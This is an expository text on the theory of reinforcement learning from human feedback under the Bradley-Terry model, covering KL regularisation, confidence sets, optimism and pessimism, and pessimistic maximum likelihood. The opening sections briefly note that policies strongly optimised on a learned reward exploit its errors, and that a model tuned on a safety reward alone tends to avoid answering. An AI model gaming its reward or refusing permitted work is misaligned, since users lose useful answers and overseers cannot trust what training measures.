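# Optimism and pessimism in reinforcement learning from human feedback under the Bradley-Terry model: methods, guarantees and sample complexity

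## Learning a policy from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores each action, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a function, and a slightly wrong one can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. RLHF instead fits the reward function to human feedback, most often judgements of which of two outputs is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF came about ten years later.

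The best-known use of this approach today is in large language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written, and then improve it with comparisons. Comparisons suit this last stage because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But comparisons cost money and contain noise, so the fitted reward contains errors, and training that strongly optimizes this reward tends to exploit them. Theorists study how many comparisons are needed to learn a good policy despite these errors, and whether the learner must deliberately lower or raise its estimates to guard against them.

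### Prompts, responses and labels

Liu and colleagues use one record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models, as their running example. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person who compared the two answers preferred the second. The record contains the prompt, both responses and a label for the preferred one, but no score for either.

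Theorists treat learning a policy from pairwise comparisons as a contextual bandit problem. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses among actions with unknown payouts and learns about an action only by taking it. In the contextual version, a context x (here the prompt) arrives from a fixed distribution, and the learner takes an action a (here the whole response). A policy π(a|x) gives the probability of each response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. The response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, which makes the problem simpler than full reinforcement learning, where actions change the situations the learner meets later. In one respect it is harder than the usual bandit problem, because the learner sees only which of two responses was preferred, not the payout of either.

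To get from labels to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward R(x,a), and response a beats response b with probability

P(a beats b | x) = σ(R(x,a) − R(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose two responses have rewards 0.8 and 0.3. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the better response wins about 62% of comparisons. It would win 50% if the rewards were equal, 73% if they differed by 1, and more than 99% if they differed by 5. The width of the interval in which rewards lie, R_max, therefore limits how lopsided any comparison can be. Some patterns of preference, such as a cycle in which each of three responses beats the next, fit no reward function.

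Adding 10 to both rewards makes them 10.8 and 10.3, but the difference is still 0.5, so the better response still wins 62 times in 100. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. R(x,a) and R(x,a) + c(x) assign the same probability to every possible label, so they cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. To fix the level, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the parameters of the reward function to sum to zero, while others measure every reward against that of a baseline response or policy. The shift c(x) does not affect which policy is best, because it changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount.

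### Two objectives

The simplest goal is to maximise expected reward, E[R(x,a)], where the prompt x is drawn from its distribution and the response a from the policy. The best policy always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Zhu and colleagues analyse this objective. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe its drawbacks for language models: a model that always gives the top-scoring response loses variety in its output, and a model that maximises a reward for safety alone tends to avoid answering. The objective also depends entirely on the learned reward being right at its highest point, where an overestimate is most likely.

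Practitioners therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on example answers. The KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = E[R(x,a)] − (1/η)·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference rarely gives. A small η means a strong penalty. (Many papers write β for 1/η.)

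This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Let Z be the sum over all responses of π_ref(a)·exp(ηR(a)), and define the Gibbs policy for R as

π_R(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(ηR(a))/Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(a) = (1/η)·[log π_R(a) − log π_ref(a) + log Z]. Put this into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

J(π) = (1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_R).

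The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_R. So the Gibbs policy π_R is the unique maximiser, and the objective value of any other policy π is lower by exactly (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_R).

In the earlier example, the two responses have rewards 0.8 and 0.3. If the reference policy gives each half the time, the Gibbs policy gives the better one 51% of the time with η = 0.1, 62% with η = 1, and more than 99% with η = 10. If the reference gives the better response only 1% of the time, η = 10 raises that to about 60%. Adding a constant to both rewards multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels against Z, so the ambiguity of the Bradley-Terry model does not affect the Gibbs policy either. A Gibbs policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference can give, however large η is.

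### Fixed data, growing data and the measures of success

In the offline setting, the learner receives n previously collected comparisons and must produce a policy from them alone. In each round of the online setting, a prompt arrives, the learner chooses two responses, a person labels the pair, and the learner updates its estimate before the next prompt. Industrial practice lies in between. Xiong and colleagues describe developers who send new versions of a model to raters about once a week, and they note that Meta began preference training for LLaMA 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the mixture throughout.

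The suboptimality of a policy is the value of the best policy minus its own value, under whichever of the two objectives is in use, and a policy with suboptimality at most ε is ε-optimal. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a method needs to reach ε. In the online setting, where every round uses some policy, regret is the sum of the policies' suboptimalities over T rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an online method runs for T rounds and one of its T policies is picked at random, the expected suboptimality of that policy is the regret divided by T. Regret of order √T therefore gives an expected suboptimality of order 1/√T, so the method needs about 1/ε² rounds to reach ε.

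Theorems state such rates up to constants and logarithms, which can be large. With the constants set to one, the growth looks like this:

| Target ε, with rewards between 0 and 1 | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares rates for regret and sample complexity with and without a KL penalty. The classical limits without one are √T and 1/ε², while recent work reaches log T and 1/ε with one. These results do not conflict, because the penalty changes the target used to measure loss. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons under the 1/ε² rate, but only twice as many under the 1/ε rate. After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, an average loss of 0.01 per round, whereas log T is about 9. A method with log T regret would reach the same average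 loss after roughly 650 rounds.

Nearly all of these guarantees assume realisability, meaning that the true reward function belongs to the class that the learner searches. A common choice is the linear class R(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩, where φ(x,a) is a list of d numbers that a pretrained model computes from the prompt and response, and only the weights θ are unknown. In language models, d is in the thousands. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The number of comparisons in the theorems for this class typically grows with d, and this alone raises the counts well above those in the table.

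### Three ways to act on an uncertain estimate

The learner estimates R from the comparisons, usually by maximum likelihood, and calculates how far off each estimate may be. Suppose it has three candidate responses to one prompt, with rewards measured from a common baseline, and each true reward lies within the stated margin of its estimate.

| Response | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
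| A | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 ± 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Under the plain objective, a learner that trusts the estimates picks B. Pessimism means ranking by the lower bound, and it picks A. Optimism means ranking by the upper bound, and it picks C, the response with the lowest estimate of the three. (With a KL penalty the same three rules apply, except that each produces a Gibbs policy or another spread of probability where the plain objective produces a single pick.)

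The sensible rule depends on whether more data will follow. If the data are fixed, nothing will correct a wrong choice later, so it makes sense to pick the response whose reward has the highest lower bound. This pessimistic choice loses at most 2b(best) in reward compared with the truly best response, where b(a) is the margin of response a. The best response's true reward is at most its lower bound plus 2b(best), and the chosen response's true reward is at least its own lower bound, which is no lower than that of the best response. If A is the best response, the loss is at most 0.10, however little the data contain about B and C.

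The plain estimate has no such protection, as Chen and colleagues show with a two-armed bandit that gives numerical rewards. One arm has mean reward 1 and the other 0, both with noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain N − 1 plays of the good arm and one play of the bad arm. The single play of the bad arm gives a reward above 1 with probability at least 0.15, and the average for the good arm is below 1 half the time. Picking the arm with the higher average therefore loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however many times the good arm is played. Subtracting a margin from each average prevents this, because the margin is wide for an arm with only one observation.

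When new comparisons keep arriving, a pessimistic learner can keep making the same mistake. It would go on choosing A, the interval for C would stay as wide as it is, and if C is in fact worth 0.95, the learner would lose at least 0.30 in every round without finding out. An optimistic learner chooses C, which is the right choice if C is good. If C is poor, the new labels lower its upper bound until the learner chooses another response. By the same argument as before with the roles exchanged, an optimistic pick loses at most 2b(pick), twice the margin of the chosen response, and the learner gains data on that response. Margins shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, so large losses cannot continue for long. For a bandit with A arms and numerical rewards, Chen and colleagues derive regret of order √(AT) over T rounds, up to logarithms. On fixed data, the same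 rule would be reckless, since the learner would settle on C because so little is known about it.

### What the data must cover

The two bounds on loss also explain the conditions that offline theorems place on the data. Pessimism needs a small margin only at the best response, so the data need to represent well only the responses of one good policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. Chen and colleagues measure it by the largest ratio between how often the best policy gives a response and how often the data contain it. If the best response makes up one twentieth of the data, the ratio is 20, and pessimism in the bandit needs of order 20/ε² observations, or 2,000 for ε = 0.1 before constants and logarithms. The plain estimate can go wrong wherever the margin is wide, and the classical safeguard is all-policy coverage, which requires the data to represent well the responses of every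 candidate policy. This is very demanding for text, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. With comparisons, the good response must also have been compared with responses that connect it to the other candidates, because each label carries information only about a difference.

### Where the ideas came from

Optimism is the oldest of these ideas. William Thompson formulated the bandit problem in 1933, Herbert Robbins popularised it in the 1950s, and Lai and Robbins proposed upper confidence bounds in 1985. Auer and colleagues, among others, later proved guarantees for a finite number of rounds. In research on duelling bandits, which dates from about 2009, the learner plays two arms and sees only which one wins, instead of receiving a payout. Xiong and colleagues trace the theory of RLHF back to this work. Pessimism came from offline reinforcement learning,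 where Jin and colleagues and Rashidinejad and colleagues analysed lower confidence bounds in 2021. Zhu and colleagues applied it to human comparisons in 2023, for linear rewards and the objective without KL regularisation. Xiong and colleagues then studied the KL-regularised objective for both fixed and growing datasets.

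## Estimating rewards from comparisons and bounding the error

Pessimism and optimism both need a reward estimate and a margin of error that holds with high probability. These are difficult to get from preference data because almost every response appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a chatbot arena that has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, about 26,000 for each model, which is enough to fit a separate score for each one. Fitting N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N·log N comparisons, but a preference dataset with N responses typically has N/2. For 100,000 responses, the dataset would have 50,000 comparisons, while fitting separate scores would take more than a million.

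In 1973 Springall modeled each contestant's score as a weighted sum of its known features. Every comparison then helps to fit the same weights, and even a new contestant gets a score. The linear class R(x,a) = ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩ applies this idea to prompts and responses.

### The likelihood of the labels

For comparison number i, let u_i be the features of the preferred response minus the features of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model the observed label had probability σ(⟨θ, u_i⟩), so the log-likelihood of n independent labels is

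log-likelihood(θ) = Σ_i log σ(⟨θ, u_i⟩).

The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that maximises this sum. Sun and colleagues point out that this is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. The sum is concave in θ, so standard optimisation methods find its maximum. If two responses have the same value for a feature, that feature cancels in u_i, so comparing them gives no information about its weight.

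Comparison i contributes (1 − σ(⟨θ, u_i⟩))·u_i to the gradient of the sum. This is 0.01·u_i if the current weights give the observed winner a 99% chance of winning and 0.9·u_i if they give it a 10% chance, so labels that are unlikely under the current weights move the estimate most.

If raters compare responses A and B n times and choose A k times, the maximum-likelihood estimate of A's reward minus B's is log(k/(n − k)). With 62 wins in 100 it is 0.49, close to the true difference of 0.5 in the last section's example. With 100 wins in 100, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so it has no finite maximizer. Zhu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length at most B and assume that feature vectors have length at most L, which keeps every reward between −LB and LB.

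### What the comparisons cover

The accuracy of θ̂ depends on which pairs the raters saw. The data covariance matrix summarises this:

Σ_D = (1/n)·Σ_i u_i u_iᵀ.

If θ₀ denotes the true weights and Δ = θ̂ − θ₀ the error, then ΔᵀΣ_DΔ is the average of ⟨Δ, u_i⟩² over the dataset. Each ⟨Δ, u_i⟩ is the error in the predicted reward difference for pair i, so this average is the mean squared error on the pairs in the data. Reversing a label changes only the sign of u_i, so u_i u_iᵀ stays the same. Σ_D therefore depends only on the pairs, and a developer can compute it before anyone labels them.

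Take three responses to one prompt, each with its own weight. Raters compare A with B in 90% of cases and B with C in 10%, and they never compare A with C. Write Δ_A, Δ_B and Δ_C for the errors in the three rewards. The mean squared error is

0.9·(Δ_A − Δ_B)² + 0.1·(Δ_B − Δ_C)².

If the square root of the average squared error is at most r, the estimated difference between A and B can be off by at most r/√0.9, or 1.05r, and the difference between B and C by at most 3.16r. The error for A and C is the sum of these two errors, which can be as large as √(1/0.9 + 1/0.1)·r, or 3.33r. A small average error on the data therefore allows a much larger error on a pair that is rarely or never compared directly.

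Zhu and colleagues note that with one weight per response, Σ_D is the Laplacian matrix of the graph whose edges are the compared pairs. The matrix is always zero in the direction that shifts all rewards equally, and the sum-to-zero condition on the weights removes this direction. If the graph has two unconnected parts, the matrix is also zero in a second direction, because raising every reward in one part by the same amount doesn't change the probability of any label.

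With thousands of features, some directions usually have no data. Analysts then replace Σ_D with Σ_D + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, so that the matrix has an inverse. In effect, this adds a little artificial evidence in every direction, and the error bound needs an extra term to account for it.

### The error bound and its proof

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues is the basic result for linear rewards. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

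√(Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)Δ) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where C is a universal constant and γ depends on the range of rewards. Ignoring the λ term, the error falls as 1/√n and grows as √d. A smaller failure probability costs little: going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.0001 raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 9.2, which hardly matters next to a d in the thousands.

The proof starts from the curvature of the loss. Let the loss be minus the log-likelihood divided by n. Its matrix of second derivatives is the average of σ′(⟨θ, u_i⟩)·u_i u_iᵀ, where σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is the slope of the logistic function. If γ is the smallest slope that any allowed reward difference can produce, the curvature in every direction is at least γ times that of Σ_D. Moving from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ therefore raises the loss by at least (γ/2)·ΔᵀΣ_DΔ, beyond the linear change that the gradient at θ₀ predicts. (Zhu and colleagues omit the ½, which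 the constant C absorbs.)

The next step is to bound the size of that gradient. With unlimited data, the gradient at the true weights would be zero, so whatever remains is label noise. The two responses in each pair are put in a fixed order before labeling, and x_i is the first response's features minus the second's. The gradient is then the average of −V_i·x_i, where V_i is 1 − p_i if the first response wins and −p_i if it loses, and p_i is the probability that it wins under the true weights. The V_i are independent, have mean zero and are at most 1 in absolute value. The proof measures the gradient g by gᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹g, which gives little weight to noise in directions where the data vary a lot. Each of the d directions contributes at most 1/n on average, for a total of at most d/n. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms then gives a high-probability bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

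The two facts combine because θ̂ minimises the loss, so its loss is no higher than that of θ₀. The linear change must therefore outweigh the curvature term:

(γ/2)·ΔᵀΣ_DΔ ≤ −⟨g, Δ⟩ ≤ √(gᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹g)·√(Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)Δ).

Without the λ term, and with E = √(ΔᵀΣ_DΔ), the inequality becomes (γ/2)·E² ≤ (size of g)·E, so the error E is at most 2/γ times the size of g. Restoring λ adds at most λ·(2B)² to the squared error, because two weight vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart. Zhu and colleagues suggest taking λ of order (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms in the squared-error bound the same order. λ can be zero if Σ_D is invertible or if the sum-to-zero condition rules out every invisible direction.

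The d in the bound is often larger than necessary. The proof uses it as an upper bound on the sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of Σ_D, since each term is at most 1. If the features of sensible responses vary mainly in a few hundred directions, most terms are close to zero and the sum is far below the model's feature dimension d, which is in the thousands.

### From the lemma to a confidence set

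Call the right-hand side of the lemma r. The weight vectors θ that satisfy

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ r

form an ellipsoid around θ̂, and the true weights lie inside it with probability at least 1 − δ. The ellipsoid is short in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and long where they hardly differed. In the direction of an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, it extends r/√(s + λ) from the centre.

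To get an interval for two responses a and b to the same prompt, let w be the difference of their features. Every θ in the ellipsoid predicts a reward difference within

r·√(wᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹w)

of the estimate ⟨θ̂, w⟩. This expression has the same role as the margins ± 0.05, ± 0.20 and ± 0.45 in the last section's table. For the chain from A through B to C, set C = 1 and δ = 0.05, let rewards differ by at most 1, and take 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions. Then r is about 0.125, and the margins are 0.13 for A against B, 0.39 for B against C and 0.42 for A against C. Pessimistic methods evaluate a policy by the least favourable reward function in the set, and optimistic ones by the most favourable.

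The lemma holds for a fixed list of pairs with labels that are independent given those pairs, so it suits offline data. When the learner chooses each pair based on earlier labels, the independence step in the proof no longer works as written, and the analysis needs inequalities that allow each term in a sequence to depend on earlier ones.

### The price of lopsided comparisons

The constant γ is the slope of σ at the largest possible reward difference D:

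γ = σ(D)·(1 − σ(D)) = 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D)).

The slope of σ is 1/4 at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Where σ is nearly flat, a large change in reward hardly changes the labels. A response that leads by 5 points wins 99.3% of comparisons and one that leads by 6 wins 99.8%, so telling the two leads apart takes a great many labels. The table below shows how the lemma's factor 1/γ² grows. Its last column gives the number of comparisons needed to bring the bound down to 0.1 for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, with C = 1, δ = 0.05 and the λ term left out.

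| Largest difference D | Win rate at D | γ | 1/γ² | Comparisons for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 | 11 million |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 490 | 200 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 22,600 | 9.3 billion |

Even the smallest of these counts is about seven times the 1.5 million open-source pairs that Meta used to start preference training for LLaMA 2. The counts are not forecasts, because C is unknown and the effective number of directions may be far below 4,096. But the growth from row to row comes only from γ, so more compact features would not slow it.

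D measures reward relative to the noise in the labels. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each rater adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and chooses the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry probabilities result if the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.8. A large D therefore means that raters agree almost unanimously about some pairs.

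Zhu and colleagues state Lemma 3.1 with γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), which sets D = LB. D should be 2LB, the full width R_max of the reward interval, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by that much. The paper's own proof of the lemma uses 2LB, as do its Theorem 4.2 on rankings and its bound for nonlinear rewards. The correction doesn't change the dependence on n and d, but it greatly increases the constant. With LB = 2.5, 1/γ² rises from about 200 to about 22,600.

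Part of the factor is due more to the proof than to the problem. If all n comparisons are of a single pair with reward difference D, the classical large-sample variance of the estimated difference is 1/(γn). For D = 5 this is 150/n, while the corresponding term in the lemma is 22,600/n. The extra 1/γ arises because the proof allows every V_i to be as large as 1, although the variance of V_i is σ(1 − σ), which is as small as γ for a lopsided pair. The proof also applies the smallest slope to every pair, even if most pairs are closely matched and have slopes near 1/4. Several later papers try to remove the exponential factor.

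### Reward classes that are not linear

Suppose the learner searches a finite class of N reward functions that contains the true one. The functions need not be linear, and there is no matrix Σ_D, but likelihood still separates good candidates from bad ones. Wu and colleagues bound the sum of squared errors in the predicted win probabilities over the compared pairs by a constant times log(N/δ).

To see why, fix a candidate R and consider the square root of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed labels under R divided by their probability under the truth. For one label whose two probabilities differ by q, the expected value of this root is at most 1 − q²/2, and therefore at most e^(−q²/2). Multiply over all n labels, and the root times exp(½·Σq²) has expected value at most 1. By Markov's inequality this product exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. So with probability at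 least 1 − δ, none of the N candidates exceeds it. The maximum-likelihood estimate is at least as likely as the truth, so its root is at least 1, which leaves

Σq² ≤ 2·log(N/δ).

Dividing a difference in probability by the slope, which is at least γ, gives the difference in reward. The sum of squared errors in reward differences is therefore at most (2/γ²)·log(N/δ), with γ taken at D = R_max. For rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of the logarithm is about 52. Wu and colleagues give 2e, about 5.4, because they do not square the slope, but this does not affect any of the rates.

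The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, log(N/δ) is 16.8 and the sum of squared errors is at most 870. The root-mean-square error per reward difference is then at most about 0.29 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.09 with 100,000. These averages are over the pairs in the data. For new pairs from the same distribution, Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same order on the expected squared error.

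Each step of this argument conditions on the past, so it also covers a learner that uses earlier data to choose its next pair. Dividing δ by T makes the bound hold in all T rounds at once and changes the logarithm to log(NT/δ). In the example with T = 10,000, the logarithm rises from 16.8 to 26.0. The confidence set in round t contains the reward functions in the class for which the squared gaps between their predicted differences and those of the current estimate, summed over all earlier pairs, plus a small λ, are at most β². Here β² is of order log(NT/δ)/γ².

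An interval for a new pair (a, b) needs a substitute for the inverse matrix. Wu and colleagues take any two functions R₁ and R₂ in the class, and let h(x,a,b) be the amount by which their predicted reward differences disagree. The uncertainty of the new pair is the largest value, over all such R₁ and R₂, of

|h(x,a,b)| / √(λ + Σ_i h(x_i,a_i,b_i)²),

and β times this uncertainty is the margin. The ratio is large when two reward functions agree on all earlier pairs and disagree on the new one. For linear rewards it behaves like the matrix expression above. In richer classes, computing it means a search over pairs of functions, which is seldom practical.

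Most classes of interest are infinite. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) assume a finite class for simplicity and note that similar arguments extend to infinite classes under conditions on covering numbers. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within a tolerance τ, and it replaces N in the bound. For weight vectors of length at most B in d dimensions, (3B/τ)^d functions suffice, and the logarithm of this number is d·log(3B/τ). The general bound therefore has the same dependence on d as Lemma 3.1, up to a logarithmic factor.

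Neural networks fit this scheme less well. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to rewards that depend smoothly but nonlinearly on the parameters, but the bound gains a term proportional to the curvature of the reward function. That term does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open whether it can be removed. Sun and colleagues bound the error in a network's predicted preference probabilities, and their bound does go to zero, assuming that training ends near the global minimum of the loss. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls as n^(−s/(s+d)), where s measures the smoothness and regularity of the true preference probabilities and d is the dimension of the network's input embedding. With s = 2 and d = 10, halving this quantity takes 64 times as many comparisons. With s = 2 and d = 4,096, the exponent is about 0.0005, so the theorem shows that the estimate converges, but the bound barely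 shrinks at any realistic sample size.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Raters often rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater chooses each of the K responses as the best with probability proportional to e^R, then chooses among the remaining ones by the same rule until all are ranked. For three responses with rewards 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the order from highest to lowest reward has probability 0.486 × 0.574, or about 28%, against 17% for a random ranking. With K = 2, the model is Bradley-Terry.

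One can fit the rewards by maximising the likelihood of the full rankings, or by splitting each ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treating these as independent comparisons. OpenAI took the second approach for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model trained with RLHF. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so this approach does not maximise the true likelihood. Its estimates still converge to the true rewards as the number of rankings grows, because under Plackett-Luce any two responses in a ranking follow the Bradley-Terry model.

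Zhu and colleagues prove error bounds of order √(d/n) for both estimators, where n counts rankings and Σ_D averages over all pairs within them. In large samples, the full-ranking estimator is more precise. As n grows, the error of each estimator, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution. The full-ranking estimator's covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which is the classical limit on precision, and the split estimator's covariance is larger. The bound for the full-ranking estimator has an additional factor K⁴ under the root, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis.

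Their simulation supports this. They drew three-dimensional features and weights at random, generated between 10 and 500 rankings, and compared the estimators for K = 4 and K = 9. Both converged, but the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, by a wider margin at K = 9. This advantage depends on raters following the Plackett-Luce model, which the simulated raters did exactly. Splitting rankings into pairs requires only that the pairwise probabilities be correct, whereas the full likelihood also assumes that people rank by repeatedly picking a favorite from the remaining options. Long rankings are also hard for raters. Zhu and colleagues keep K small in their analysis and cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options.

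## Pessimistic maximum likelihood with a fixed dataset

Given a confidence set for the reward, Zhu and colleagues score each policy by its lowest expected reward over the reward functions in the set, then choose the policy with the highest score. They call this method pessimistic MLE. Its objective has no KL penalty.

### The algorithm

The learner starts with n labelled comparisons, a distribution of prompts and a fixed reference vector v. It then takes four steps.

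1. Fit the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂.
2. Form the confidence set of radius r around θ̂ from Lemma 3.1, which contains the true weights θ₀ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For each policy π, average the features of its responses over prompts and subtract v. Call the result w_π = E[φ(x,π(x))] − v. The pessimistic value Ĵ(π) is the smallest value of ⟨θ, w_π⟩ over all θ in the set.
4. Return the policy with the largest Ĵ.

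The minimum in step 3 has a closed form. Define the coverage norm of a policy as

N(π) = √(w_πᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹w_π).

Every θ in the ellipsoid equals θ̂ + u for some u with √(uᵀ(Σ_D + λI)u) ≤ r. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, ⟨u, w_π⟩ is at least −r·N(π), and the choice u = −r·(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹w_π/N(π) attains this value. Therefore

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, w_π⟩ − r·N(π).

The pessimistic value is the estimated value minus a penalty, and the penalty is large when the policy's average features point in a direction along which the compared responses hardly differed.

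This formula takes the minimum over the full ellipsoid, but Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero and to have length at most B. Those restrictions can only raise the minimum, so the formula is at least as pessimistic as the definition. The guarantee below holds for both versions.

### Only the error on the best policy counts

Let J(π) be the true expected reward, and let J′(π) = ⟨θ₀, w_π⟩, which is J(π) minus the constant ⟨θ₀, v⟩. For the best policy π\* and the returned policy π̂,

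J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J′(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

If the confidence set contains θ₀, each bracket has a simple bound:

- Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ 0, because π̂ maximises Ĵ.
- Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂) ≤ 0, because Ĵ is a minimum over a set that contains θ₀.
- J′(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*) = ⟨θ₀ − θ̂, w_π\*⟩ + r·N(π\*) ≤ 2r·N(π\*).

Adding them up gives Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy is at most

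2r·N(π\*) = 2C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)·N(π\*).

(The theorem in the main text has C where the proof ends with 2C, which makes no difference because C is an unspecified constant.)

The same decomposition with the plain estimate ⟨θ̂, w_π⟩ in place of Ĵ gives a bound for the greedy policy, r·N(π\*) + r·N(π_greedy). The second term, which pessimism avoids, can be large because the learner picks π_greedy for its high estimated value, and a policy with a large coverage norm can have a high estimate through luck alone. Xiong and colleagues also point out that the estimate and the policy depend on the same data, so one cannot treat the policy as fixed when bounding the error of the estimate.

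The lower bounds hold for all policies at once whenever the set contains θ₀, so the guarantee does not depend on the number of policies. The proof also does not require π\* to be the best policy, so the returned policy's value is at most 2r·N(π) below that of any policy π. If the data cover the best policy badly but a nearly best one well, the guarantee against the nearly best one still applies.

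### Single-policy coverage as a formula

For linear rewards, single-policy coverage means that N(π\*) is at most a moderate number Λ, while all-policy coverage requires N(π) ≤ Λ for every candidate policy π.

When Σ_D is invertible and λ = 0, the condition N(π\*) ≤ Λ is equivalent to

Σ_D ⪰ (1/Λ²)·w_π\* w_π\*ᵀ,

where ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalue. In terms of errors, any error Δ in the weights satisfies |⟨Δ, w_π\*⟩| ≤ Λ·√(ΔᵀΣ_DΔ). The error in the value of the best policy is thus at most Λ times the root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a definition from Zhan and colleagues that extends this idea beyond linear rewards. It takes the error in the predicted gap between a target policy and a baseline policy, divides it by the root-mean-square error on the data, and uses the largest such ratio over the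 reward class.

With one prompt and one weight per response, the norm N can be computed from the comparison counts. If raters compared the best response only with a baseline response, and did so in a fraction f of all comparisons, then N = 1/√f. If f is 1/20, N is about 4.5 and N² is 20. Theorem 3.2 requires on the order of d·N²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, so the factor N² = 1/f has the same effect as the coverage ratio in a bandit with numerical rewards.

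With many prompts, N(π\*) depends only on the average features of the best policy. Errors that point in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel in that average, so a policy can have a small coverage norm even if the dataset covers its responses to some prompts poorly.

### The reference vector

Earlier pessimistic methods for numerical rewards had no vector v. Zhu and colleagues introduce it because comparisons identify only differences in reward. In their example, two responses to one prompt, P and Q, have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1), so Σ_D is 1 in the second direction and 0 in the first.

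With v = 0 and λ = 0.0001, the coverage norm is 100.005 for P and 100 for Q. Both norms go to infinity as λ goes to zero, so the guarantee becomes useless even though the data directly compare the only two responses. The penalties also nearly cancel when the learner ranks P against Q, so it acts almost like a greedy learner. With v set to the features of Q, the norm is about 1 for P and 0 for Q. The learner then picks P only if P's estimated lead over Q exceeds about r.

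Subtracting a constant vector changes the penalties, as the example shows, so it can change which policy the pessimistic learner picks. Zhu and colleagues remark that the subtraction does not change the induced policy, which is true for a policy that maximises one fixed reward function. Their rule of thumb is to subtract the feature vector that occurs most often in the data.

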